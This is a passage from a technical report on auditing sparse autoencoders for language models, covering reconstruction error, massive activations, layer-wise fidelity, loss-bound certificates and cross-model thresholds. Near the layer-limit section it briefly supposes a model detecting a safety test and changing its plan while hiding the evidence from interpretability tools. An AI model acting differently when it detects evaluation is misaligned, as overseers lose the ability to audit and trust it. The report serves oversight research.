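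Deshpande also showed that this freedom exists in a real model, by adding a term to the training loss that penalises differences between readouts from the original activations and from the reconstructions. The experiment used three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. The two SAEs in each pair had the same initial weights and training data, but only one was trained with the extra term. The term reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6% to 11.4%, while reconstruction error changed by less than a third of a percent.

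The improvement was uneven. Of a large set of random readouts, 67% to 69% became clearly more accurate, 9% to 10% became clearly less accurate, and the rest changed little. The effect on the model's own behaviour was also mixed. Compared with the ordinary SAEs, the new ones lowered the KL divergence on ordinary web text by 1% to 2.6%, but they also lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on 2,048 prompts in which the model must work out which of two named people received something. An auditor who looked only at the average KL divergence would have chosen the SAE that was worse at this task.

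The better readouts did not lead to cleaner latents either. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, classifiers using five latents did very slightly worse with the new method across 60 concept families.

In a synthetic experiment, Deshpande specified which family of readouts the training procedure should protect. Distortion of those readouts fell by 25%, with no measurable increase in reconstruction error. An auditor might one day ask a developer for an SAE that protects the concepts the audit is about. But so far the evidence for protecting chosen concepts comes only from artificial data, and the main language-model result comes from one layer of one small model.

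### When a few huge values dominate the score

The equal-error examples treat every direction alike, but in many real models a few extremely large values, called massive activations, put most of the variance along a single direction. These values help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention whatever the text is about.

Delisle and Tan give a simple way to correct a reconstruction score for this. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then:

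FVU outside the dominant direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

For the Qwen SAEs discussed earlier, it converts a total FVU of 0.037% into 33%. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% of its value on every model measured.

The model relies on the dominant direction, but that direction carries little information about the text. Deleting it raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44. Classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion averaged 86% accuracy with or without it, and 39% using only this direction. A score that rewards an SAE mainly for reconstructing this direction is therefore a poor guide to whether the SAE captures the concepts an auditor would look for.

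The large values also use up latents. On the 2% of Qwen tokens with the largest activation norms, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with the dominant one, so an auditor reading the latents on such a token would learn almost nothing about its content.

To test a remedy, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained the SAE on what was left, and added the direction back to the reconstruction. The table compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained this way. The interpretability column gives the change in a score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, for the 100 latents with the largest effect on the loss.

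| Model | Explained variance, all directions | Outside dominant direction | Outside, after remedy | Change in loss gap | Change in interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 67.0% | 78.2% | −44% | +0.20 |
| GPT-2 | 99.56% | 85.9% | 86.3% | −8% | +0.26 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.14% | 77.4% | 77.7% | −10% | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.17% | 74.5% | 75.7% | −3% | −0.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.33% | 79.2% | 79.4% | −5% | −0.04 |
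| Gemma-2-9B | 93.33% | 78.3% | 78.5% | −3% | +0.01 |

The Qwen SAE is the best in the table by the usual score and the Gemma-2-9B SAE is the worst, but the Qwen SAE is the worst of the six outside the dominant direction.

The remedy worked very well for Qwen but did much less elsewhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top latents became less interpretable, and the drop is too large to be chance. The drop on Gemma-2-2B is borderline, and Gemma-2-9B hardly changed. The Llama result may be due to the model's massive activations occurring mostly at the start of a text. A latent that responds only to the first token is easy to describe, and the remedy removes the need for such latents. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction held only 11% of the variance, and the remedy did not make the top latents more repeatable between training runs. In every model tested, the remedy changed the accuracy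 of classifiers based on 20 latents by less than one percentage point on average.

An auditor can check for the problem without retraining anything by reporting the error outside the first principal component alongside the total error. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two widely used public collections, the two figures were nearly the same. For Qwen Scope, a collection for Qwen models, the error outside the first component was typically about 99 times the total. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Rescaling activations has a similar effect. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which rescale each activation before encoding it, the ratio was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

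### Checks on the missing part

These results give an auditor good reason to examine the error directly, starting with how it varies by topic. Suppose 99% of the test tokens are web text with a normalised error of 10%, and 1% are transcripts of an agent at work with an error of 60%. If the activations vary equally on both kinds of text, the overall error is 10.5%, which looks fine despite the high error on the transcripts. The auditor should divide each topic's error by the same variance, so that narrow topics don't look worse than they are. The KL divergence or task accuracy for each topic is also worth reporting, because Deshpande's SAEs improved on average text while getting worse at a specific task.

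The average can also hide bad tokens within a topic. A mean KL divergence of 0.05 could come from 0.05 on every token, or from 5 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. Gurnee's results looked more like a mixture of many ordinary reconstructions and many very bad ones. An auditor can report the mean over the worst 1% of tokens alongside the overall mean, then read those tokens to see whether they share a subject. This needs a large sample, because the auditor has to test about 30,000 tokens for a 95% chance of including even one example of a failure that affects one token in 10,000.

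The most direct check is to look for the audited concept in the unreconstructed part. The auditor uses labelled examples to train the same type of simple classifier separately on the original activation x, the reconstruction x̂ and the error e, then tests each on new examples. In the French and safety-test example, a classifier for safety tests would be right every time on x and on the first SAE's error, but no better than chance on that SAE's reconstruction.

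| Works on x | Works on x̂ | Works on e | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The SAE captures the concept |
| Yes | No | Yes | The SAE loses the concept |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The SAE captures part of the concept, or distorts it |
| No | No | No | A simple classifier can't find the concept in the model here |

If a classifier can detect a concept from the reconstruction x̂, that doesn't mean any single latent represents the concept, so the auditor still has to test the latent that the finding relies on. A classifier can also detect a concept from the error e when the reconstruction hasn't lost it. For example, if an SAE reconstructs the signal for French text 50% too strongly, a classifier can use the error to detect French, although the reconstruction has lost no information about French. The auditor should also retrain the classifier with shuffled labels, because a classifier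 with thousands of inputs can fit a small set of examples by chance.

To find out whether the model uses what the SAE missed, the auditor can remove the concept from the error and put the rest back. If p is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1:

x_edited = x̂ + e − (p·e)p

Without the last term, this is the original activation, so a change in the model's answer would mean that the model relies on the part of the concept that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the answer doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't rely on that part, because the classifier may have found a direction that correlates with the concept but that later layers don't use.

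All of this requires labelled examples, which an auditor looking for unknown problems won't have. The auditor can instead train a second SAE on the error, as Engels and colleagues did, and check its latents for concepts missing from the first. Their second SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, so a concept missing from both dictionaries could still be in the model.

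## How error varies across layers

SAEs for the same model can preserve its predictions well at one layer and ruin them at another. Part of the difference comes from the model and part from how developers train and test SAEs. An auditor has to separate the two before setting a fidelity threshold for any layer.

### Three causes of layer differences

The damage that an SAE does at a layer is the product of three numbers:

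KL divergence = V × FVU × g

V is the variance of the activations at that layer, and FVU is the fraction of that variance the SAE leaves unexplained, so V × FVU is the average squared error. The last number, g, is the KL divergence per unit of squared error, which shows how strongly the later layers respond to the error.

Suppose layer 5 of a model has a variance of 100 and an SAE with an FVU of 10%, while layer 25 has a variance of 2,500 and an SAE with an FVU of 20%. The squared errors are 10 and 500. If g, the KL divergence per unit of squared error, is 0.04 at layer 5 and 0.0002 at layer 25, the KL divergence is 0.4 at layer 5 and 0.1 at layer 25. The later SAE has 50 times the squared error and twice the FVU, but produces a quarter of the KL divergence.

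Variance (V) differs greatly between layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, that activation lengths can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Transformer layers usually rescale their input to a standard length before using it, so g tends to fall as V rises, and longer activations don't necessarily lead to more damage. Activation length still affects training. In the earlier worked example, an L1 penalty with λ = 1 reduced the French latent from 4 to 3.5 and switched the safety-test latent off. If every activation were ten times as long, the same penalty would reduce the French latent only from 40 to 39.5, and the safety-test latent would stay on.

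A developer who uses the same penalty for every layer gets SAEs that differ in sparsity and shrinkage. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, an older post on GPT-2, describes very different L0s across layers for SAEs trained this way. McDougall and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing each layer's activations by a fixed number so that the activations have a mean squared length of one.

Reconstruction scores at different layers depend on how variance is spread across directions, as well as on the size of the activations. In one experiment on Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction held 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the final layer. If an SAE at each layer rebuilt that direction perfectly but missed 20% of the remaining variance, explained variance would be about 98.6% at layer 12 and 82% at the final layer. The layer 12 SAE would pass a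 90% threshold and the final-layer SAE would fail, although both capture 80% of the variance outside that direction.

SAEs also fit some layers worse than others, and the pattern depends on the model. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) trained SAEs with 16 active latents at ten depths of a model of clinical records. Explained variance was almost 100% at the input, lowest at layer 6, and partly recovered towards the output. The input is probably easy to reconstruct because a token's vector there hardly depends on its context, so an SAE can come close to memorising the vocabulary.

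*DLM-Scope* (2026) covers a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes. Its deeper layers typically needed more active latents to reach comparable explained variance, so later layers are not always easier to reconstruct. At some shallow layers, inserting the SAE even lowered the model's loss.

Error sometimes differs between layers because some SAEs haven't finished training. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3 8B, only the SAE for layer 24 had finished training on all 8.5 billion tokens, and the rest were early checkpoints. An auditor who compared the layers without reading the card could wrongly conclude that layer 24 is unusually simple.

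### Residual stream, attention and feed-forward outputs

Within a layer, an SAE can read the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block, or the residual stream after both have added to it. McDougall and colleagues found roughly the same FVU at all three sites, but a consistently larger loss gap for the residual stream. The earlier results from Gupte and colleagues fit this pattern.

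According to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the likely reason is that everything the later layers receive passes through the residual stream, so even a small relative error there can significantly degrade the model's performance. A block's output is only one of many contributions to the stream, so a large error in it leaves the others intact.

The 2026 results for Qwen3 seem to contradict this. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs on the residual stream and feed-forward outputs recovered the model's performance better than SAEs on attention outputs. The team suggests that attention outputs depend more on relations between tokens, which makes errors in them more harmful.

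A simpler explanation is that the two groups may have used different scores. The Qwen3 team describes its score as how far the original performance "can be recovered", but gives no formula. If the score measures recovery relative to deleting the activation, attention SAEs could score worse even while doing less damage, as in Gupte's data. The teams also read the attention output at slightly different points, the Qwen3 team after the block's final matrix multiplication and the Gemma team before it.

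On Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream and feed-forward outputs recovered most of the model's performance at layers 0 and 1, did much worse at layers 2 to 4, and then improved gradually up to the last layer, 27. Explained variance was substantial throughout, so a threshold on it could have missed the dip. The team proposes that features mix more strongly at layers 2 to 4 than elsewhere. Delisle and Tan note that early feed-forward blocks produce massive activations, which could also explain the dip, because an SAE that got them slightly wrong could disturb attention in the rest of the model. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation on these SAEs.

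In Qwen3-4B, SAEs on the middle feed-forward outputs had notably low explained variance, while those on attention outputs had high explained variance. Yet the feed-forward SAEs were better overall at recovering the model's performance. An auditor therefore can't apply one site's explained-variance threshold to another, even within the same model.

### A certificate for one layer

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (June 2026) presents a framework that turns the comparison between layers into a mathematical guarantee, an upper bound on the original model's loss based on measurements made with the SAE in place. If the SAE destroys too much information, the bound is too high to be informative.

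The method starts by making the loss bounded. With V now standing for the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p for the model's probability of a token, the smoothed probability is:

p̃ = 0.5p + 0.5/V

This step ensures that the losses of any two predictors on the same text differ by at most Δ, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. Without it, a single token with a probability near zero could make the loss arbitrarily large, and testing on a finite sample could not rule this out.

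The auditor then runs calibration text through the SAE and collects every latent that appears among the k strongest on any token. This set is the pool. On N fresh samples of text, the auditor measures the quantities on the right of the bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

R ≤ R̂ + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ) / 2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ) / 2N)

R is the original model's average loss on all text from the same source. The table explains the terms and gives their values for an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with N = 10,000 and δ = 5%.

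| Term | Meaning | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| R̂ | Loss with the SAE in place, using only latents in the pool | 6.2 |
| ε̂ | Loss gap, averaged without regard to sign | 0.9 |
| Δη̂ | Charge for samples that need a latent outside the pool | 0.05 |
| Last two terms | Margins for sampling error | 0.75 |
| Total | Upper bound on the original model's loss | 7.9 |

The proof has three steps. First, the original model's loss on any sample is at most the loss with the full SAE plus the absolute difference between the two losses. The difference is absolute so that a rise on one sample can't cancel a fall on another. Second, restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing unless a sample requires a latent outside it. This happens on a share η of samples and changes the loss by at most Δ each time, so the average loss changes by at most Δη. Third, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average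 is likely to be from the true average, gives the three margins, one for each quantity the auditor estimates. All three shrink as N grows.

The study calls a certificate non-vacuous if its bound is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all V tokens in the vocabulary, which is log₂V, or 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

It also reports a stricter version of the bound, which adds a penalty for the number of pools of the same size that the auditor could have drawn from the dictionary. At layer 30, the penalty raises the bound from 7.9 to 13.7 bits. The study includes the penalty as a stress test and notes that it isn't statistically necessary, because the auditor fixes the pool before looking at the evaluation samples.

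### Llama-3-8B from layer 4 to layer 30

The study applied the method to SAEs at eight layers of Llama-3-8B, using web text in sequences of 32 tokens. Losses and KL divergences are in bits, and the original model's loss was 5.29. The floor is the bound with unlimited evaluation samples, when the margins are zero. The last column gives the first sample size at which the stricter version beat uniform guessing.

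| Layer | KL divergence | Top-token agreement | Loss with SAE | Loss gap | Uncovered samples | Floor | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | never |
| 8 | 11.14 | 0.0% | 15.15 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | never |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | never |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | never |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 450,000 |
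| 24 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 150,000 |
| 28 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 10,000 |

With the SAE at layer 4, the model almost never predicts the same next token as it does without the SAE, while at layer 30 it does so two times out of three. The trend toward better fidelity in later layers is strong, although KL divergence is slightly higher at layer 28 than at layer 24.

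Scores on three multiple-choice tests follow the same trend. On HellaSwag, the original model scored 63%. With the SAE at layer 4, it scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the SAE at layer 30, it scored 58%.

Layers 4 to 16 cannot be certified from these measurements, however many evaluation samples the auditor collects, because their floors are above the limit of 16.97 bits. Layer 16 misses by only 0.08 bits, and more calibration text would probably be enough to get it certified. Its loss and loss gap add up to 16.17 bits, which would pass, but uncovered samples add another 0.88. Cutting the uncovered share from 5.2% to 4.7% would be enough, and at layer 30, doubling the calibration text cut that share from 1.8% to 0.3%. Layers 4, 8 and 12 would fail even with no uncovered samples.

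The large sample sizes in the last column come mainly from the optional penalty. At layer 20, the main theorem needs about 280 samples to beat uniform guessing, compared with 450,000 for the stricter version.

### Separating local error from amplification

An early layer could do badly because the SAE reconstructs its activation poorly (a high FVU in the formula at the start of the section) or because the many layers that follow enlarge a small error (a high g).

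To separate the SAE's error from the model's amplification of it, the study ran the original activation and the reconstruction through only the next h layers, then measured the KL divergence between the distributions obtained from the two outputs. At h = 0 or 1, at most one later layer has processed the error, so the divergence mostly reflects the SAE. Its growth as h increases shows how much the model amplifies the error.

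Distance to the output doesn't fully explain the differences between layers, because they were already present a short distance downstream. At layers 4 and 8, the divergence was noticeable at once, became severe within one or two layers, and ended above 11 bits. At layers 12 to 20, it started lower but grew a lot on the way to the output. At layers 24 to 30, it started low and stayed nearly flat. The study concludes that later layers have both better reconstructions and weaker error amplification.

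This test is useful, but it doesn't fully separate the SAE's error from the model's amplification of it. A divergence measured just after layer 4 may not be on the same scale as one measured just after layer 28, because early activations are further from the form that the model's output step takes as input. A large error can also grow faster than a small one because it pushes the activation outside the range of inputs that later layers normally receive. The strong amplification at layers 4 and 8 could therefore be partly due to the poor reconstructions there. An auditor could check this by adding errors of the same relative size at every layer, for example by moving each activation 10% of the way towards another real activation. Any remaining difference in growth would then come from the model and not the SAE.

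GPT-2 small showed a much flatter pattern. The study tested six layers from 0 to 10, and the bounds from the main theorem stayed close together. The stricter version varied more, but only because the pool penalty did, and that difference shrank with larger samples. GPT-2's layers do differ somewhat, as Gurnee's tests showed, but nothing like Llama's collapse at the early layers. The steep pattern may therefore come from Llama, its SAEs, or how the study used them.

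### What a certificate is worth

Layer 20 received a certificate even though the SAE changed the model's top prediction on almost two thirds of tokens. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 63% to 44%, losing half of its margin over guessing. Its accuracy on WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, fell from 70.5% to 56%.

An SAE could more than double Llama's loss, from 5.3 to 11.1 bits, and still receive a certificate. The bound includes the increase in loss twice, once in the loss with the SAE and again in the loss gap. If the SAE raises the loss by ε bits and the pool covers everything, the floor is about 5.29 + 2ε bits, which stays below 16.97 as long as ε is less than 5.84.

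The certificate guarantees that the original model's loss is below a certain value, but the auditor can already measure that loss without an SAE. With the 10,000 samples used for layer 30, a direct bound is 5.5 bits, much tighter than the certificate's 7.9 bits. The study acknowledges this and presents the certificate as a way to find where the SAE loses information. A stricter bar would make the certificate more useful for an audit. Only layer 30 would pass if the floor had to be within 2 bits of the original model's loss, and no layer would pass if the limit were 1 bit.

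The bound responds to missing rare latents even when the average loss barely changes. In one check at layer 30, the study dropped every latent that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text. The measured loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits, but 89% of samples now needed at least one missing latent, and the certificate was lost. The bound adds 17 bits for each of these uncovered samples, which greatly overstates the damage. Still, the result is a useful warning to auditors looking for rare concepts that an SAE can lose many rare latents without visibly affecting the loss.

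A certificate also applies only to text like the evaluation samples. The study kept the pool fixed and replaced some or all of the tokens with random ones. All three models it tested kept their certificates when 15% of the tokens were random but lost them when all of the tokens were.

The study's appendix contains a strong reason not to attribute the damage to Llama's early layers yet. To treat all models alike, the study kept only the 64 strongest latents on each token, but EleutherAI had trained the Llama SAEs to use 192. The published results don't show how much of the damage at layer 4 comes from dropping the other 128.

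The effect could be large. At layer 30, the number of samples needed for the stricter certificate fell from about 774,000 with 16 latents to 61,000 with 32, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. The study varied the number of latents at only one layer of each model. If early layers spread their information over more latents than late ones do, a common limit of 64 would worsen their results most and could produce much of the pattern in the table. A simple test would be to run all eight layers again with 192 latents.

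Unequal training could also explain the differences between layers. The model card for EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, apparently the set the study used, lists the training data but not how long each layer's SAE was trained. The near-total failure at layers 4 and 8 could also come from errors on a few tokens. Llama's massive activations occur mostly at the start of a text, and in 32-token sequences the first token is a larger share of the data than usual. If 64 latents can't reconstruct that token's activation well enough, attention could go wrong at every later position. An auditor could test this by leaving the first token's activation unchanged.

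For now, the Llama results show that these SAEs, used in this way, are unreliable at early layers, but not that those layers are inherently hard to describe with a sparse dictionary.

### Replacing several layers at once

The tests described so far each replaced the activation at one layer. An auditor who wants to trace a computation through the model may need SAEs at several layers at once, and then each SAE after the first receives activations that earlier reconstructions have changed.

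In a simple model of this, each SAE adds an error of size e, and the layers between one SAE and the next multiply any existing error by a. After m replacements, the largest possible error is:

E = e(1 + a + a² + … + aᵐ⁻¹)

If four SAE replacements each add an error of e = 0.1, and the layers between them multiply existing error by a, the total error is 0.4 when a = 1, 1.5 when a = 2 and about 0.19 when a = 0.5. The actual total is usually smaller than this because errors in unrelated directions partly cancel. An SAE can also remove some of the incoming error, because it can only output combinations of its own latents. But an activation unlike anything in its training data could cause it to use the wrong latents altogether.

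Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured how single-layer damage combines. They call the measure overinteraction:

overinteraction = loss gap with all layers replaced − sum of the single-layer loss gaps

If four SAEs each raise the loss by 0.5 alone and by 1.4 together, overinteraction is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6. When ordinary SAEs replaced layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, overinteraction was strongly negative, especially with few active latents, so together they raised the loss by less than the sum of their separate increases. This could be because the SAEs lose much of the same information, or because further errors do less harm when a model's predictions are already poor.

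The increase in loss from replacing several layers together can be large even when it is less than the sum of the increases from replacing each one alone. On Gemma 2 9B, Poduval and colleagues replaced four to seven layers in order, with 160 active latents at each. Ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.4. If these figures are in natural-log units, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of 5 to 11. An explanation built on all those latents would describe a badly damaged model.

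The auditor has to run this test in order, so that each SAE receives what the previous replacements produced. Poduval and colleagues also report a version in which every SAE receives the original model's activation. With ordinary SAEs on the residual stream, that version can't show errors compounding, because the last reconstruction overwrites the whole stream and the earlier SAEs have no effect on the output.

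The proposed remedy, ReSAE, avoids describing the same information again at every layer. It fits a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one, then trains the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. To reconstruct the later activation, it applies the map to the earlier reconstruction and adds the later SAE's output. On Gemma 2 9B, this roughly halved the damage from replacing several layers in order, to between 0.7 and 1.1.

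On Pythia, ReSAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs did at 160 or 320 active latents per layer (L0), but worse at very low L0. Ordinary SAEs explained more variance at every L0, 82% to 90% compared with 78% to 86% for ReSAEs. A threshold on explained variance would therefore favour ordinary SAEs even where ReSAEs preserved predictions better.

Part of the ReSAE's advantage may come from using more latents. Its reconstruction of the fourth layer depends on the latents at all four layers. With 160 latents per layer, a reader may have to follow 640 to explain one activation, compared with 160 for an ordinary SAE. A fairer comparison would match the total number of latents used in each reconstruction.

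### Setting limits by layer

If the aim is to limit damage to the model's predictions, the auditor can set a limit on KL divergence and derive an FVU limit for each layer. In the example at the start of the section, the SAE at layer 5 had an FVU of 10% and a KL divergence of 0.4, and the one at layer 25 had an FVU of 20% and a KL divergence of 0.1. If KL divergence is proportional to FVU at each layer, a KL divergence limit of 0.1 allows an FVU of 2.5% at layer 5 and 20% at layer 25. The auditor should check this assumption with SAEs of several L0s at each layer, because it can fail for large errors.

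Using the same KL limit at every layer is still too lenient near the output. The model has done most of its computation by then, so an SAE can preserve the next token while losing the concepts that led to it. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* includes an example in which the model has to infer that Mira, a violinist, is not completely "silent" on stage. With an SAE at layer 12, the model predicted an exclamation mark instead of "silent". With one at layer 24, it predicted "silent" almost exactly as it did without an SAE, but the most relevant of the three top latents pointed towards the words "silent", "silence" and "quiet", which match the prediction without showing how the model reached it.

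This example is only one prompt, but the problem could be serious for an audit. A model might detect a safety test at a middle layer, change its plan, and represent only the resulting answer in the last few layers. A developer who could choose the layer would have an incentive to submit an SAE from near the output, where fidelity is highest but the evidence may be least useful.

The auditor should choose the layer before seeing any fidelity scores. With labelled examples, they can train a classifier for the concept they are auditing on the original activations at each layer, then pick a layer where the classifier works well and where editing the concept changes the model's behaviour. They can then test whether the SAE at that layer preserves the concept. If it doesn't, a higher-fidelity SAE at another layer can replace it only if the concept is present there too.

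The SAE should run with the L0 and activation rule used in training, and its developer should report the training length for each layer. For a finding that spans several layers, the limit should apply to the damage measured with all the SAEs inserted at once, because neither the single-layer scores nor their sum reliably predicts it.

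## Testing whether one threshold can serve different models

A fidelity threshold can serve several models only if passing it means roughly the same thing for each. An auditor could define the threshold in at least six ways, each of which holds one quantity constant across models and lets others vary.

| Rule | Held constant across models | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum explained variance | Share of the activations' variance that the SAE captures | What that variance contains, and how much the missing part affects the output |
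| Maximum loss gap | Average damage to next-token prediction | How much ability the damage represents |
| Minimum loss recovered | Damage relative to a comparison point, such as deletion | How bad the comparison point is |
| Minimum compute equivalent | Share of training compute that the damage is worth | Which abilities suffer |
| Minimum margin over a random baseline | Improvement over an SAE without learned structure | Absolute fidelity |
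| Limit on damage to the audited behaviour | Share of that behaviour that survives | Everything else the model does |

### Rules based on activations

In many models, most of the variance in activations lies along one direction that carries little information about the text. Delisle and Tan measured this direction's share of the variance at the middle layer of each model. The last column gives the share of the remaining variance that an SAE would have to explain to meet a standard of 95% explained variance, assuming it reconstructs this direction perfectly.

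| Model | Variance along one direction | Needed from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 77% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 24% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | none |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | none |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | none |

An SAE for GPT-2 could pass the threshold by reconstructing a single dominant direction, while an SAE for Gemma-2-9B would also have to capture most of the content outside it. Excluding the first token of each text would solve this for only some models. It cut the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The same threshold can also differ in strictness between generations of one model family. Excluding the dominant direction made almost no difference in Gemma Scope, but in Gemma Scope 2 it made the unexplained share about 2.1 times as large, so an SAE scoring 95% would leave about 10% of the content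 outside that direction unexplained.

Setting the threshold as a margin over a baseline corrects for activations that are easy to reconstruct. With 16,384 clusters, Heimersheim's clustering explained 87% of the variance at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and 75% at layer 4. Requiring an SAE to beat this baseline by 15 points would set the threshold at 90% for layer 4 but at an impossible 102% for layer 3. Requiring it to close half the gap between the baseline and 100% is more sensible, and gives thresholds of about 94% for layer 3 and 88% for layer 4.

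However, the result depends on the baseline. When Heimersheim first described each activation with 100 principal components and then clustered what was left, the baseline at layer 3 rose to 95%, above the 94% that would have been enough to pass. The choice of random baseline also matters. In Korznikov's experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the trained SAE beat the soft-frozen version by 7 points of explained variance and the frozen encoder by 38. A margin rule therefore means little unless it specifies the baseline.

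### Rules based on loss

A maximum loss gap limits the damage to predictions directly, but the same gap represents more lost ability in a better model. Suppose that a model's loss consists of a fixed amount that no training could remove, plus a part r that shrinks in proportion to compute^(−a). If an SAE raises the loss by g, a similar model would reach the same loss with this share of the original compute:

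c = (1 + g/r)^(−1/a)

With a = 0.15 and a loss gap of 0.1, c is 53% for a model with r = 1 and 11% for a model with r = 0.25, which would need about 10,000 times as much training compute. A fixed limit on the loss gap therefore becomes more lenient as models improve. A limit of 0.1 would allow a loss increase equivalent to losing about half of the smaller model's training compute, but almost nine tenths of the larger one's.

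A minimum compute equivalent has the opposite effect. At 50%, it would allow a loss gap of 0.11 for the smaller model and 0.027 for the larger one. This seems the most meaningful of the three loss rules, but it depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss. If the larger model's loss above that level, r, were 0.2 instead of 0.25, its compute equivalent would fall from 11% to 7%. An auditor and a developer who fitted slightly different scaling curves could therefore disagree about whether an SAE had passed.

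The way a model splits text into tokens also affects the comparison, because evaluators usually report loss per token. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's average five, a gap of 0.5 bits per token is 0.125 bits per character for the first model and 0.1 for the second. Reporting the gap per character would solve this particular problem.

### Three models under the same rules

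*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* gives losses for three models with and without an SAE. The table applies three rules to these losses: a loss gap of at most 0.5 bits, at least 95% of the loss recovered relative to uniform guessing, and the stricter version of the study's certificate, which requires an upper bound on the model's loss to be below the loss from guessing. The bounds are for 2,000, 3,008 and 5,008 evaluation samples, the sizes at which the three models first passed.

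| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss (bits) | 7.189 | 5.938 | 5.300 |
| Loss with SAE | 7.385 | 6.410 | 6.214 |
| Loss gap | 0.196 | 0.472 | 0.914 |
| Loss from uniform guessing | 15.617 | 17.966 | 16.969 |
| Loss recovered | 97.7% | 96.1% | 92.2% |
| Certificate's bound | 13.962 | 16.906 | 16.464 |
| 0.5-bit limit | pass | pass | fail |
| 95% limit | pass | pass | fail |
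| Certificate | pass | pass | pass |

For Llama, the recovered share is (16.969 − 6.214) / (16.969 − 5.300), or 92.2%. The 95% limit allows a loss gap of 0.42 bits for GPT-2, 0.60 for Gemma and 0.58 for Llama. The allowed gap is larger for Gemma and Llama because they predict better than GPT-2 and have larger vocabularies, both of which increase the difference between the model's loss and the loss from uniform guessing.

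Uniform guessing is also a very weak baseline. If the auditor instead used a predictor based only on token frequencies, and its loss was 10 bits for all three models, the shares would fall to 93%, 88% and 81%. Every model would then fail the 95% limit without any change to its SAE.

The results change again if the rule is based on behaviour. The study also measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests with the SAE in place. On HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25%, GPT-2 fell from 34.3% to 33.3%, Gemma from 54.7% to 45.5%, and Llama from 63.4% to 58.2%. These drops are 11%, 31% and 14% of the models' margins over guessing. If the auditor allowed a model to lose one fifth of its margin, Llama would pass and Gemma would fail, although Llama's loss gap is almost twice as large. The same happens on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where Gemma lost 24% of its margin and Llama 14%. On WinoGrande,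 both would fail. GPT-2 scored 51% there without an SAE, and guessing scores 50%, so it had almost no margin to lose.

These results don't rank the models by how well SAEs can describe them, because the SAEs differ too. The SAE for GPT-2 is applied to the residual stream halfway through the network, and the one for Llama is applied near the output. The dictionaries have 24,576 latents for GPT-2, 131,072 for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma. The study limits each SAE to 64 active latents, but Llama's was trained with a higher fixed number and the other two with an L1 penalty. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* itself warns against interpreting the results as an effect of model size.

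The losses are also smoothed, as the certificate requires, so they understate some of the damage. If an SAE lowers the probability of Llama's next token from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, the ordinary loss on that token rises by 13.3 bits, but the smoothed loss rises by only 1.2. A 0.5-bit limit on ordinary losses would be stricter, and how much stricter would depend on how often each SAE makes errors like this.

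### What happens as models get larger

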